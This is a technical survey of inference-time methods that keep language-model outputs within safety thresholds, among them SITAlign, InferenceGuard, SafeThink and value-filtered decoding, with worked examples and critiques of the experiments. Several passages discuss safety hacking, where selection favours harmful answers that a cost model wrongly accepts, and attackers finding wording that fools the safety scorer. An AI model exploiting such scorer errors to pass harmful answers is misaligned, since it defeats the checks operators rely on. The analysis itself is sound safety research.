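Pandit and colleagues bound how much errors in the reward and cost models can change the soft rule's choices. The bound grows exponentially with the largest possible score, which includes λ times the largest cost. The guarantee against violations needs a large λ, which makes this bound useless. At λ = 180, overestimating the cost of an answer near the limit by 0.05 can lower its score by 9, enough to cancel the highest reward in the example. The paper doesn't report an experiment comparing the soft and hard rules, so whether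 the soft rule helps in practice is still unknown.

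## SITAlign: enforcing thresholds at every token

SITAlign (Satisficing Inference-Time Alignment) calculates a new multiplier before the language model writes each token, whereas LARA sets one multiplier before deployment and uses it for every prompt. The operator picks one objective to maximise, such as helpfulness, and sets a threshold for each of the others, such as harmlessness. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues proposed the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025).

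### Satisficing, and why the threshold was −12

"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Simon argued in 1956 that people and animals mostly behave this way because they have limited information and ability to compute. For example, a shopper who finds an acceptable jam may buy it every month without comparing the others.

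SITAlign borrows from Simon the idea that some goals only have to reach an acceptable level. Unlike Simon's shopper, who saves effort and doesn't maximise anything, SITAlign maximises its main objective and needs far more computation than ordinary generation.

To see whether harmlessness is such a goal, Chehade and colleagues took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpful and harmful answers, and sampled 20 answers to each from Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bands, put the same number of answers in each, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. The harmless share rose with the score and was over 90% among answers that scored at least −12. They took this as evidence that a score of −12 is enough.

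Up to one answer in ten above −12 is still harmful by GPT-4's ratings. The researchers found this level of risk acceptable, but an operator worried about weapons advice might well not. The 90% figure also depends on each band having the same number of answers. If most of a real system's answers land just above −12, more than a tenth of them could be harmful. Selecting for helpfulness could raise that share further through safety hacking.

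### How SITAlign chooses a token

At each position in the answer, the method goes through four steps:

1. Take the ten tokens that the language model considers most probable.
2. For each token, have a model write the rest of the answer, and score the finished text on every objective. These scores are the token's values.
3. Calculate a multiplier λ for each objective that has a threshold.
4. Multiply each token's probability by exp((helpfulness value + λ × harmlessness value)/β₁), rescale the results so that they add up to one, and draw a token.

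This is LARA's tilted distribution, with β₁ in place of β, applied to ten tokens instead of to complete answers.

Step 2 is there because reward models are trained on complete answers and can score fragments inaccurately. It comes from *Transfer Q Star* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which showed that the choice of model used to write the completions matters. A token's ideal value is defined by the best possible continuation, so estimates based on an untuned model's completions tend to be too low for promising tokens. *Transfer Q Star* instead uses a model already tuned for the objective. If the model was tuned for a different objective, the method reweights each completion by how much more or less likely a correctly tuned model would be to write it. In three experiments, GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as those from an approximate version of CD, which uses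 the untuned model, on 65% to 67% of prompts.

In SITAlign's main test, the completions came from a model chosen for helpfulness, so they may understate how harmless an answer could become with further steering. The algorithm in *Transfer Q Star* also generates only one completion per token, so an unlucky completion can make a good token look bad.

### One step with three tokens

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, β₁ is 1 and the harmlessness threshold is −12.

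| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness value | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Harmlessness value | −20 | −10 | −5 | |
| Original probability | 50% | 30% | 20% | −14.0 |
| Probability with λ = 0 | 78% | 17% | 4% | −17.6 |
| Probability with λ = 0.177 | 33% | 42% | 25% | −12.0 |

Maximising helpfulness alone favours token 1 and lowers the average harmlessness to −17.6. A multiplier of about 0.18 brings the average back up to −12, which satisfies the constraint. But the constraint limits only the average, so the system still picks token 1 a third of the time, even though that token's value of −20 is far below the threshold.

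The final score can still change after token 1 is drawn, because the value of −20 is an average over the ways the answer could continue. SITAlign solves the same problem again at the next token, so if some continuations would score well, it can steer towards them. But if all ten candidates have values below −12, no choice of probabilities can raise the average to −12. The published algorithm has no rule for abstaining in that case, and it doesn't check the finished answer against the threshold. An operator could add that check by scoring the finished answer once.

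### The approximate multiplier

No simple formula gives the exact λ. LARA finds it by searching, which takes little computation when done once before deployment. Chehade and colleagues argue that repeating a search at every token would take too much, so they approximate the function that λ should minimise with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at λ = 0. A one-line formula gives the parabola's lowest point.

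The published formula contains what looks like a mistake. The function to minimise includes log Z, where Z is the number that rescales the probabilities, but the derivation approximates Z itself. It also sets Z to 1 at the starting point, which ignores the effect of helpfulness on the probabilities. In the three-token example, the formula gives

> λ = (−12 + 14) / 235 ≈ 0.009,

where −14 is the average harmlessness under the original probabilities and 235 is the average of its square. The exact value is about twenty times larger. With λ = 0.009, token 1 keeps a 77% chance and the average harmlessness is −17.4, barely better than with no penalty.

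Even a correct parabolic approximation of log Z gives λ ≈ 0.26 and an average of −9.4, which is much stricter than the operator asked for.

An approximation is also probably unnecessary. With ten candidates and one threshold, a binary search only needs to add up ten numbers a few dozen times. A 7-billion-parameter model does billions of calculations to produce a single token, so the search would add almost nothing to the total.

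### What the completions cost

Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and each of the ten candidate tokens at every position gets one completion that brings the answer to that length. The first position requires ten completions of 99 tokens, the next requires ten of 98, and so on. The total is 49,500 tokens, as much text as 495 complete answers. Two reward models would also have to score 1,000 completions each. Doubling the answer's length roughly quadruples the number of completion tokens, so a 1,000-token answer requires about five million.

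The ten completions at each position can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports no running times and doesn't compare SITAlign with constrained best-of-N. With the same amount of computation, an operator could run that simpler method on several hundred complete answers. Every returned answer would reach the threshold, though such a large N risks safety hacking.

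Acting at fewer positions would also save computation. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) intervenes only where the model is very uncertain about the next token, on the view that good and bad answers diverge there. Combined with best-of-N, this gave a better balance of reward and computation than best-of-N alone. The method relies on a trained value function, which takes extra memory but avoids generating completions.

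### Multi-objective decoding, the main rival

Chehade and colleagues compare SITAlign mainly with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which weights each objective but sets no thresholds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe MOD in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The method uses one language model tuned for each objective. At each position, every model computes a probability for each possible next token. For each token, MOD raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product.

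Suppose a helpful model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.3, while a harmless model gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. With equal weights, MOD scores A at √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 and B at √(0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.39, so it picks B. It switches to A once the helpful model's weight passes about 0.70.

In theory, each tuned model is a tilted distribution like LARA's, with its own reward in the exponent, so multiplying the weighted probabilities adds the weighted rewards. This holds for complete answers. Shi and colleagues treat the token-by-token version as an efficient approximation.

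MOD needs far less compute than SITAlign because it uses no reward models and generates no completions, although all the tuned models have to be in memory and share a tokenizer. Its weights stay the same for every prompt, so a weight that makes one answer safe enough may be too weak or needlessly strict for other prompts. SITAlign also adds up weighted scores, but it recalculates the weight at every token and sets it to zero when the threshold is already met.

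### What the experiments measured

Chehade and colleagues ran three evaluations, each with a different model.

| Prompts | Model | Objective to maximise | Objective with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source |

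GPT-4 rated each method's answer and the unsteered model's answer from 1 to 10. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the method's answer was rated at least as high as the unsteered model's. On the main objective, SITAlign beat MOD in all three evaluations, by 22.3% for helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF and by about 10% for helpfulness on Anthropic-HH. MOD had higher win-tie rates on the objectives with thresholds.

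The researchers counted a threshold as met if the win-tie rate on that objective was 50%. They didn't report how many answers scored above −12, which is a very different measure. At a 50% win-tie rate, GPT-4 rated the steered answer as less harmless than the unsteered one on half of the prompts. Comparing two samples from the unsteered model would give a rate at least as high, since each sample would win equally often and ties count as successes. The test therefore doesn't show that SITAlign made Zephyr safer.

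It also makes the 22.3% hard to interpret. SITAlign was more helpful and MOD more harmless, which could simply mean that they balanced the two goals differently. A fairer comparison would adjust MOD's weights until it also had a 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness, and then compare helpfulness.

The researchers also varied the threshold on the first two datasets. Stricter thresholds lowered the win-tie rate for helpfulness and slightly raised the one for harmlessness or humour, but only up to a point. Chehade and colleagues read this as support for satisficing, because going past that point reduced helpfulness without improving harmlessness or humour. The gain could also have stopped because SITAlign had no better options left, since it can only choose among ten tokens that already have a high probability under the model.

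This test shows that the threshold setting has some effect, even if the formula for λ is wrong. The settings that gave a 50% win-tie rate were −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. An operator can get useful behaviour from an inaccurate multiplier by tuning the setting based on its results, but −12 then no longer describes the answers that users receive.

The paper also gives an example in which a user asks what tools they would need to dismember a body. A model tuned for helpfulness suggested a saw, a knife and a shovel, and MOD refused. SITAlign declined to help and suggested asking a funeral director about legal ways to deal with human remains. A threshold should allow this kind of answer, although one example can't show how often SITAlign gives one.

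### What the theoretical bounds cover

Chehade and colleagues prove two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of an ideal version of itself. Both measure the shortfall in the Lagrangian, the combined objective that LARA also uses.

One bound extends a result from *Transfer Q Star* and covers the error from estimating values with completions. It assumes the system has the exact multiplier. The shortfall is then at most α times the KL divergence between the ideal answers and the reference model's, minus a nonnegative correction. Here α is the strength of the drift penalty used to tune the model that writes the completions. The guarantee is strong when the ideal answers are close to what the reference model would write.

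The other bound is meant to cover the error from approximating the multiplier λ. The proof replaces that error with the largest value λ could take, so the bound is the same whether the approximate multiplier is nearly exact or very poor. The bound therefore doesn't show that the quadratic approximation is accurate.

Neither bound limits how many answers miss the threshold, because extra helpfulness can offset a lack of harmlessness in the Lagrangian. With λ = 0.177, one more unit of helpfulness offsets a shortfall of about 5.6 units of harmlessness.

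### Later versions and follow-up work

Chehade and colleagues posted the paper on 29 May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML published it in July. Others have since trained models by solving the same kind of problem. For example, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises a weighted mix of some objectives while requiring the rest to reach minimum levels.

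Several of SITAlign's creators later built SafeThink, which keeps the threshold but drops the completions and the multiplier. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, designed for models that take in text and images and write out their reasoning before they answer. Llama Guard 3 scores the reasoning after each step. If the score is high enough, the model continues. If not, the system rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples a new step.

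SafeThink's constraint also differs from SITAlign's in requiring a minimum probability that the next step passes the threshold, so a very safe option can't offset an unsafe one. In the three-token example, the options above −12 have a combined probability of 67%, which would fail a requirement of 90% even though the average is acceptable.

Across the models that Ghosal and colleagues timed, SafeThink cut the average success rate of attacks from 44.0% to 5.3%, and accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at 63.5%. Responses took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer. Correcting the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. The researchers chose the inserted phrase using 500 samples from the four benchmarks that supplied the attacks, so the phrase might work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

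One of their experiments also points to a limit of SITAlign, which only reweights the model's most likely tokens and so can't do much when none of them leads to a safe output. Under attack, the best of 20 next steps from the unmodified model still fell below the safety threshold, while two samples were enough once the phrase was in place.

When Ghosal and colleagues repeated the threshold test, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses above their threshold safe. The share levelled off there, so a stricter threshold would remove few of the remaining unsafe responses, which the safety model scores as highly as the safe ones.

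*Swiss-Knife* (2026) deals with unreliable scores by comparing candidates with one another instead of maximising a score. It proves that a small error in the rewards can change the selection probabilities only slightly, but can completely change which candidate has the top score. On a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the method scored 0.797, against 0.750 for the best of five other methods.

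## InferenceGuard: tracking the remaining safety budget during search

SITAlign limits an average over the ways an answer might continue, so some finished answers can still miss the threshold. InferenceGuard is meant to keep every answer within its limit. It gives each answer a fixed budget of harm, subtracts harm from that budget as the text grows, and searches for the most helpful answer that doesn't use it up. Ji and colleagues introduced the method in February 2025 with a proof that an ideal version almost surely stays within the budget. In their tests, the working version stayed within it for 91.04% of answers with one language model and 100% with another.

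### Writing as a constrained decision problem

The method treats text generation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, which has a cost and leads to a new state. The cost and the new state depend only on the current state and the action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state.

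A constrained Markov decision process adds a second cost and a limit on its total. In InferenceGuard, the first cost is the task cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so a lower task cost means a more helpful answer. The second is the safety cost, which measures harm. Leaving out a discount factor for now, the problem is

> minimise the expected task cost, subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ d with probability one.

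Here c₁ to c_T are the safety costs of the steps and d is the budget. The usual version limits only the average of this total across answers, so some answers can go far over budget.

In text generation, adding a chosen token always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness is in the system's own choices. The best solution is therefore the answer with the highest reward among all those with a total cost of at most d. This is the constrained selection problem introduced at the start, with every possible sequence of tokens as a candidate.

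### How the budget replaces the constraint

InferenceGuard tracks the remaining safety budget. Suppose the budget d is 10 and the system has written three blocks of text with costs of 2, 3 and 6. The remaining budget falls to 8, then 5, then −1. The third block takes the total over the budget, so the search rejects it and looks for another. A replacement with a cost of 4 would leave 1.

Adding this number to the state is called state augmentation. The technique comes from reinforcement learning for machines such as robots, where it is essential because you can't tell from a robot's position how much damage it did on the way there. With text, the words so far already determine how much of the budget has been used, so keeping a running total mainly avoids recalculating it.

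Once the budget is part of the state, the constraint can become part of the cost:

> new task cost = the ordinary task cost, if the remaining budget is above zero;
> new task cost = n, otherwise.

The number n is very large. If n is 1,000, an over-budget answer has a cost of 1,000 however helpful it is, while an answer within the budget with a reward of only 2 has a cost of −2. Minimising the new cost therefore favours answers within the budget, and the most helpful answer among those. Unlike the multiplier in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, n doesn't need careful tuning, and making an answer safer doesn't lower its cost once it is within the budget.

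The full method also discounts later costs. With a discount factor γ, the cost at step t counts γ^t times as much, and the update becomes

> new budget = (old budget − cost) / γ.

Ji and colleagues trained their critic with γ = 0.999. A cost at the 128th token then counts about 88% as much as one at the start, so the discounting hardly matters for short answers. A cost at the 2,000th token would count only 14% as much, which makes this γ a poor choice for long answers whose dangerous part comes at the end.

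Tracking the budget also requires that safety costs never be negative. InferenceGuard's cost model came from Safe RLHF, whose cost models give negative scores to text they classify as safe. If those scores were counted unchanged, harmless text would increase the remaining budget. An opening with a cost of −15 would raise it from 10 to 25, enough to allow a later passage with a cost of 20. This would be the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues describe, but within a single answer. Their remedy of replacing negative costs with zero would work here too.

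### The almost-sure guarantee

The proof of the safety theorem is essentially one argument about an infinite penalty n. With that penalty, a policy with any chance of going over the budget has infinite expected cost, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. An optimal policy whose expected cost is finite must therefore have no chance of going over.

The theorem assumes that task costs are bounded and never negative. Taken literally, the experiments break this assumption, since a reward of 10 is a task cost of −10. Adding the same large enough constant to the task cost of every finished answer fixes this by making all the costs positive without changing their order.

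A finite penalty is enough for text. If task costs lie between 0 and 20 and at least one answer fits the budget, any penalty n above 20 makes every over-budget answer worse than every answer within budget.

The other conditions are much harder to meet. A policy with finite cost has to exist, so the guarantee does not hold for any prompt where the cost model scores every possible answer as over budget. The system also has to solve the problem exactly by finding the best of all token sequences, and no practical search can do that.

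Even an exact solution is safe only according to the cost model. Ji and colleagues promised "formal safety guarantees" without this qualification in the abstract they posted in February 2025. In a later version, they added that the guarantees hold with respect to the given cost model and with sufficiently large penalties.

### How the search works

In place of an exact solution, InferenceGuard uses a form of beam search that adds text in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens in all. In the main experiments, each round goes as follows:

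1. Generate 128 continuations, each one block long, from the partial answers kept so far.
2. Score each continuation for safety and helpfulness.
3. If none of them is safe, ban the tokens that appeared in the failed blocks and try once more.
4. Keep the best 32 and start the next round.

Partial answers are hard to score for the reasons given at the start, so the full version trains a critic, a value function with two outputs. One predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and the other predicts its task cost. If the first output is above 0.5, the block's score is the predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty n. Once an answer is complete, the system uses its actual costs.

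Four invented blocks show the effect when the search keeps two.

| Block | Predicted chance of staying within budget | Predicted reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 6 | kept, ranked second |
| 2 | 0.55 | 9 | kept, ranked first |
| 3 | 0.45 | 10 | gets the penalty |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4 | dropped |

Block 2 ranks first even though the critic estimates a 45% chance that it will end over the budget. That is far from "almost surely" staying within it, but the search can still reject later blocks.

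To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five answers from the language model for each of 37,400 training prompts, about 187,000 in total, and scored them with the reward and cost models. The critic therefore learns what happens when the unmodified model finishes an answer. With Alpaca-7B, only 29% of ordinary answers stay within the budget, so the critic may reject many openings that the search could have completed safely. Because the two predictions are separate, an operator can change n without retraining the critic.

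### Why the critic reads the model's internal state

The critic takes as input two sets of numbers that the language model computes anyway, rather than the text itself. The model uses the first set, the hidden state, to compute its next-token probabilities. It stores the second set, the keys and values, so that it can refer back to earlier tokens. These numbers already contain much of what a reader of the text would need to know, so the critic can be fairly small, with about 0.7 billion parameters compared with 7 billion for the language models in the tests.

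A second theorem supports this design by showing that the best policy based on the internal state is also optimal for the original text problem. The proof compares that policy only with others based on the internal state, but this probably excludes little, because the keys and values cover the whole text.

The design requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a model through an API doesn't normally have. The selection method from Nguyen and Tran-Thanh doesn't need this access. InferenceGuard can run without its critic by applying the reward and cost models directly to partial answers, if those models can score unfinished text.

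### Results on Alpaca and Beaver

Ji and colleagues used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF to test the method on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF. They counted an answer as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

The rival methods were built to maximise reward alone, so the researchers subtracted five times the cost from the reward in each one. ARGS, which also appeared in the LARA experiments, uses this penalised reward to pick each token. RE-Control uses a value function to adjust the model's hidden states as it generates text. The researchers also made versions of best-of-N and beam search that use the budget instead of the penalty. The table shows best-of-N with 200 samples and the other searches with 128.

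| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| RE-Control, penalty | 6.19 | 29.7% | 2.0 | 5.91 | 75.9% | 2.6 |
| ARGS, penalty | 3.21 | 75.8% | 111 | 2.26 | 81.0% | 127 |
| Best-of-N, penalty | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best-of-N, budget | 7.51 | 60.1% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
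| Beam search, penalty | 6.58 | 50.2% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

Replacing the penalty with the budget improved both reward and safety in every comparison. With beam search on Beaver, the share of safe answers rose by ten percentage points and the reward by 1.7. The penalty gave a lower average cost (−4.21 against −2.94), but more of its answers went over the limit. As in the LARA example, a linear penalty reduces helpfulness to make already safe answers safer.

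The comparison somewhat favours the budget versions, because they optimise for exactly what the safety rate measures. The researchers also used a penalty of five nearly everywhere instead of tuning it for each method. When they tried a penalty of ten for best-of-500 on Alpaca, the share of safe responses rose only from 52.2% to 54.0%, and the reward fell.

(The average costs can't sensibly be on the same scale as the budget of 10. Unmodified Alpaca had an average cost of 1.33 although about 70% of its answers were over 10, so the other 30% would have to average below −19. The averages are more likely single scores for whole answers, while the budget adds up costs along the way.)

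ARGS had a high safety rate on Alpaca but very low rewards. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers were very short, which keeps the total cost down. Any budget on accumulated cost favors short answers in this way, since each further sentence can only use up more of the budget.

Adding the budget to ARGS and RE-Control proved ineffective. The penalty does nothing while budget remains, and once the budget is gone, a method that writes one token at a time can't go back. Search helps because it can switch to other partial answers.

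On Beaver, most of the benefit came from the budget. Beam search with the budget already reached 97.4%, and its reward was 0.04 higher than InferenceGuard's. Ji and colleagues say their method achieved the highest rewards, but this difference is too small to matter.

On Alpaca, the share of safe responses was 58.9% for beam search with the budget and 88.1% for InferenceGuard without its critic. The main difference between the two methods is InferenceGuard's second attempt with banned tokens. A second attempt also means more samples, but doubling beam search to 256 continuations raised its safe share only to 61.8%, so the ban itself probably accounts for most of the gain. Adding the critic raised InferenceGuard's safe share by another 2.9 points and took six seconds longer.

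In tests on V100 graphics processors, InferenceGuard with its critic took about 65 times as long as the unmodified model on Alpaca and about 33 times as long on Beaver.

### Why more samples didn't solve the problem

The best-of-N results help explain why the ban made such a difference. About 29% of Alpaca's ordinary answers are within the budget. If every prompt had that pass rate, 20 samples would include a safe answer 99.9% of the time. Yet best-of-N with the budget returned a safe answer on only 60.1% of prompts with 200 samples and 65.7% with 500. Since it returns a safe answer whenever it samples one, all 500 samples must have been over the budget for about a third of the prompts, so Alpaca's pass rate on those prompts must be close to zero.

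Banning tokens forces the model to write something unusual. If the failed blocks began with "You", "To" or "First", the next attempt can't begin with any of those words, which makes a refusal more likely. The ban applies separately to each of the 32 positions in the block, so 128 failed blocks can rule out up to 128 tokens at each position.

Banning tokens is crude because it removes common words along with dangerous ones. If one failed block began with "I", the model could no longer begin with "I'm sorry". Some published answers read as though the model lacked the words it needed. When asked how to make someone doubt their own worth, Alpaca with InferenceGuard and its critic replied that "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves". Banned tokens may not have caused that sentence, but the drop in reward from 8.29 to 7.08 also suggests that the second attempts produced worse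 text.

### Why a guarantee of 100% became 91%

The theorem describes an exact search with an infinite penalty. The real system evaluates 128 continuations at a time, relies on a critic that makes mistakes, and tries each block at most twice. If the second attempt also fails, the published algorithm continues with the over-budget blocks and eventually returns the best answer it has, so it never abstains.

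The search and the final measurement used the same cost model to determine which answers were over the budget. The 9% of Alpaca answers that failed are therefore cases where the search didn't find an answer that the model scored as within the budget, and they don't show how accurate the cost model is.

An operator could easily remove these failures by having the system abstain whenever a finished answer's total cost is above 10. This would raise the measured safety rate to 100% and, if the evaluation used all 3,400 test prompts, replace about 305 Alpaca answers with refusals.

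Beaver's 100% result doesn't confirm the theorem either. Three-quarters of Beaver's ordinary answers were already within the budget, which makes the search much easier. No failures in 3,400 prompts would also be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%, at 95% confidence.

### One cost model guided the search and graded it

Ji and colleagues state that they used the same reward and cost models to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the answers. The safety rate therefore measures how well the search satisfied the cost model and can't show how often that model was wrong.

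Suppose that 5% of the answers the cost model accepts are harmful. A perfect search would still score 100%, because the measurement would also count those answers as safe. More than 5% of the selected answers could be harmful, since ranking by reward can favour answers the filter wrongly accepts, as the safety-hacking study showed. Beaver has a further overlap with the cost model, which comes from the same project that trained Beaver to be safe.

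When ARGS chose Beaver's tokens using the cost model without the reward model, 98.4% of the answers counted as safe, but their average reward was 0.01. The published examples from this version are barely grammatical strings of words. Meaningless text is harmless in a way, but a safety measure that rates it almost as highly as a careful answer isn't very informative on its own.

The rewards have the same problem, because the reward model that picked the answers also scored them. By those scores, Beaver's average rose from 5.83 to 10.27. Some of that gain is probably real improvement and some is probably over-optimisation, but the scores don't show how much is due to each. Comparisons between methods are a little safer, because the same models steered and graded every method. Still, a stronger search also finds more of a model's mistakes, so this grading could have favoured InferenceGuard over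 the other methods.

The LARA experiments at least used separate models for selection and grading. A better test of InferenceGuard would give its answers to human reviewers, or to a safety classifier with no connection to Safe RLHF, and count how many of the "safe" ones they reject. The published examples are mildly encouraging, but they are too few to settle the matter, and the method's creators chose them. When asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, unmodified Alpaca suggested exploiting weaknesses in the bank's network. Beam search with a penalty discouraged the attack but recommended spreading false rumours to cause a panic, and InferenceGuard refused.

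### Publication and related methods

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work under a slightly different title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). No outside group appears to have published a replication.

Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help) for future work, and said they still needed to check whether their guarantees would hold against them. The mathematics doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, but the cost model's accuracy might, because an attacker can look for wording that makes it score a harmful answer as safe.

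In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) also add up risk over the whole answer, but they designed their method to defend against jailbreaks. They mainly criticise earlier defences for rejecting too much harmless content, especially when it appears alongside harmful material. A running total could help because one suspicious phrase wouldn't necessarily stop an answer.

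*CARE*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, also goes back after a mistake but doesn't maintain many partial answers at once. A guard model checks the text as the language model writes it. When the guard detects something unsafe, the system deletes the recent tokens and has the language model reflect on the problem before continuing. This reflection gives the model some indication of what was wrong with the deleted text, whereas InferenceGuard's second attempt only rules out the words that failed.

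## Value-filtered decoding and SafeDec: removing unsafe next steps

InferenceGuard and CARE write some text, check it, and go back if it fails. Value-filtered decoding and SafeDec check each step before taking it. Value-filtered decoding is for language models and uses a classifier to predict whether the finished answer will be safe. SafeDec is for robots and uses a rule an engineer has written in formal logic. Because SafeDec needs no learned model of safety, comparing the two helps separate the problems caused by a faulty safety model from those caused by filtering one step at a time.

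### How value-filtered decoding picks a token

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues introduced the method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (May 2026), and Einbinder presented it at an ICML event that July. To choose the next token, the system draws one from the reference model, adds it to the text so far, and runs the classifier on the result. The classifier estimates the probability that the reference model would finish with a safe answer if it continued from there. The system keeps the token if the estimate is at least η, and otherwise discards it and draws again.

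This is the same as setting the probability of every failing token to zero and rescaling the rest. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and safety estimates of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. With η = 0.5, their probabilities become 0%, 60% and 40%. The ratio between the two passing tokens stays the same, whereas SITAlign's reweighting would favour the one with the higher safety estimate.

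The method uses the next-token distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, among those that exclude every token failing the threshold. It does not maximise a separate reward. In the five-candidate example at the start, a filter like this with a threshold of 0.80 would return B, C and D equally often, for a mean reward of 6.2, whereas constrained best-of-5 always returns B, for a reward of 7.5.

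Without a reward model, the operator loses the benefit of ranking but also avoids its main danger, which is that wrongly accepted answers may be ranked highest. Redrawing brings back some of that danger. The system keeps drawing tokens after each rejection until one passes, so a token that the classifier wrongly approves has more chances to be selected.

The filter is meant to leave good answers alone, so the error to watch for is a false intervention, where it changes an answer that would have been safe anyway.

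### The bound on false interventions

Suppose the classifier's prediction is exact. When the prediction first falls below η, the unmodified answer has a probability of less than η of ending safe. The fraction of interventions that are false, meaning the answer would have ended safe without them, is therefore less than η.

Now take 1,000 answers from the reference model, of which 860 are safe and 140 unsafe. With η = 0.5, fewer than half of the interventions are false, so there are fewer false interventions than correct ones. There can be at most 140 correct ones, so the filter disturbs fewer than 140 of the 860 safe answers, or 16%. With η = 0.2, there is less than one false intervention for every four correct ones, which means fewer than 35 in total, or 4% of the safe answers. In general,

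> share of safe answers disturbed ≤ η/(1 − η) × (share of unsafe answers)/(share of safe answers).

The theorem in the paper states the same bound, but replaces the last fraction with an average of (1 − p)/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the reference model answers a prompt safely. The average gives more weight to prompts that produce more safe answers, and with that weighting it equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers.

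Einbinder and colleagues prove the theorem by tracking, as the text grows, the ratio of its probability among unsafe answers to its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and if the answer will end safe, its expected next value always equals its current value. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the ratio for such an answer ever reaches a level L to at most 1/L. A prediction below η corresponds to a ratio above (1 − η)/η × p/(1 − p), which gives the bound. The proof assumes that the prediction is never exactly 0 or 1. This assumption fails at the last token, when the answer is either safe or unsafe, but the bound still holds because Ville's inequality also covers ratios whose expected value falls.

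For a single prompt, the bound reaches 100% once p falls to η, so it gives no protection on prompts that the model usually answers unsafely. A low average can hide a group of users whose harmless requests the filter often disturbs, as with refusals in deployed chatbots.

The bound doesn't cover safety, but with exact predictions any η above zero would remove every unsafe ending, because the prediction at the last token would be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, that the filtered model is at least as safe as the reference model and is safe with a probability of at least η. An operator with a perfect classifier could set η = 0.01 and have almost no false interventions, but the filter would act very late, when only odd continuations were still safe. The trade-off between safety and false interventions in the experiments therefore comes largely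 from the classifier's mistakes.

### What an inaccurate classifier does to the bound

The classifier separates safe from unsafe answers well, but its scores aren't accurate probabilities. On the three test datasets, its predictions differed from the observed safety rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Its training also gave unsafe answers more than twice the weight of safe ones, which probably pushed the predictions down. Scores that are too low can trigger interventions on safe answers, despite the theorem's guarantee. At η = 0.5, a much worse classifier that scored every partial answer 0.4 would do so on every safe answer.

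Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data instead of the theorem. They generate answers to held-out prompts, keep the safe answers, and record the lowest score the classifier gives at any point in each. With 860 safe answers and a target false intervention rate of 5%, they choose the highest threshold with at most 42 of these scores below it. This method, called conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate at or below the target as long as new prompts resemble the held-out ones.

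The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a useless one. If the scores were random, the filter would disturb 5% of safe answers without improving safety.

### Why filtering tokens isn't the same as filtering answers

Suppose the reference model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "While" 40% of the time, then completes the answer in one more step. The answer ends safe 25% of the time after "Sure" and 75% of the time after "While". The table compares discarding unsafe finished answers with filtering tokens by an exact prediction of the chance that the answer ends safe.

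| Finished answer | Reference model | Unsafe answers rejected | Token filter, η = 0.2 | Token filter, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", safe | 15% | 33% | 60% | 0% |
| "Sure", unsafe | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "While", safe | 30% | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| "While", unsafe | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

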